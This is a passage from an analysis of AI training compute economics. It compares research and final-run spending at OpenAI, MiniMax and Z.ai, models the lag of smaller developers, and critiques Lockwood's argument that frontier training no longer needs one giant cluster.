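Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu AI), published their research computing costs when they listed their shares in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared these costs with the estimated cost of training the models each company released. They matched each spending period with releases from one quarter later, because a company pays for a model's research before the model comes out.

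| Developer | Research computing, millions of dollars | Share for final runs | Final runs, millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 5,000 | 9.6% | 480 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | 141 | 22.6% | 32 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 216 | 12.3% | 27 |

OpenAI spent 15 to 18 times as much on final training runs as either Chinese company did, and the gap would be wider if all three figures covered the same months. But the leading open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones.

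Part of the explanation is that followers can skip many failed experiments. They read published research, study the leaders' products and train on text that the leaders' models produce. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. If so, MiniMax also benefited indirectly from Anthropic's chips. A follower should be able to spend a larger share of its research budget on final training runs, and MiniMax did. But Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% if its video models are excluded. Three companies are too few to settle the question.

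Better algorithms also help smaller developers, but they help the leaders too. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year, as Epoch AI assumes, a developer can match a 2025 model in 2026 with a third of the computation. Meanwhile, the leaders combine the same improvement with 5 times as much computation, so their *effective* computation grows 15 times a year. A smaller developer whose budget grows at the same rate, and whose algorithms are equally good, will be behind by:

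Delay in years = log(ratio of the two budgets) ÷ log(15)

In a simple model, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computation is ten months behind, and one with a fifteenth is a year behind. This explains how Chinese laboratories can produce strong models but rarely take the lead. The delay would be shorter if developers learned from the leaders, and longer if the leaders kept their algorithms secret. If training computation grew more slowly, the same difference in computation would mean a longer delay.

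#### Does training still need one giant cluster?

*AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* is an argument by Lockwood (2026), who helped support the training of a very large model at Microsoft and now works at VAST, a data storage company. His main example is a model he doesn't name but which is clearly OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Microsoft built a huge cluster to train it, and OpenAI released it in February 2025 at 15 times GPT-4o's price per token. Two months later, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from its developer service, which it did in July. OpenAI's first reasoning model, which Lockwood thinks was trained on a smaller and older system, was far more successful.

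Lockwood also looked at records from about two dozen training runs, which suggested that developers now prefer to train medium-sized models for hours or days on medium-sized clusters. Shorter runs are easier on the engineers who watch them around the clock, and developers find out sooner if a model is failing. He thinks companies are still finishing giant sites mostly because they planned them years ago.

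His account of the difficulty of these runs is valuable because few people with that experience write about it publicly. The wider conclusion is less well supported, because he describes the talk as partly extrapolation and opinion, and the two dozen runs may include few or none from the leading laboratories. One disappointing model is also weak evidence against large models in general, especially as the computation used in frontier runs had kept growing.

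The argument is also more about cluster size than the amount of computation. In Lockwood's own example, a run that takes a month on 10,000 GPUs takes three days on 100,000, so the GPU-hours are the same. The three-day figure is optimistic, because in MLPerf's DeepSeek-V3 test, four times as many chips trained the model only 2.7 times as fast. At that rate, Lockwood's run would take closer to six days.

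A weaker version of his claim is more convincing. Developers still need hundreds of thousands of chips, but they may no longer need them all on one campus. They can spread training over several sites, which Epoch AI lists as one way to keep scaling once training runs can't get any longer. Reinforcement learning makes this easier because separate clusters can generate text with little communication between them.

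#### Being able to train and being the best

More than five companies could train a model the size of Grok 4. Roughly half or more of the world's computing power was outside the five laboratories at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI notes that Microsoft and Amazon may have large research fleets. A company with no chips could rent 108,000 H100s for 90 days, if it could find a supplier, which would cost about $470 million at $2 per chip-hour. Huawei's Horinger site, whose chips are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, would need four months for the same run, even if its chips matched the MFU of Nvidia's.

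Competing for first place costs much more. If final training runs take only a tenth of research computing, a developer that spends $470 million on a final run has to spend over $4 billion more finding out what to train. A newcomer that can pay only for the final run has to rely on methods other developers have made public.
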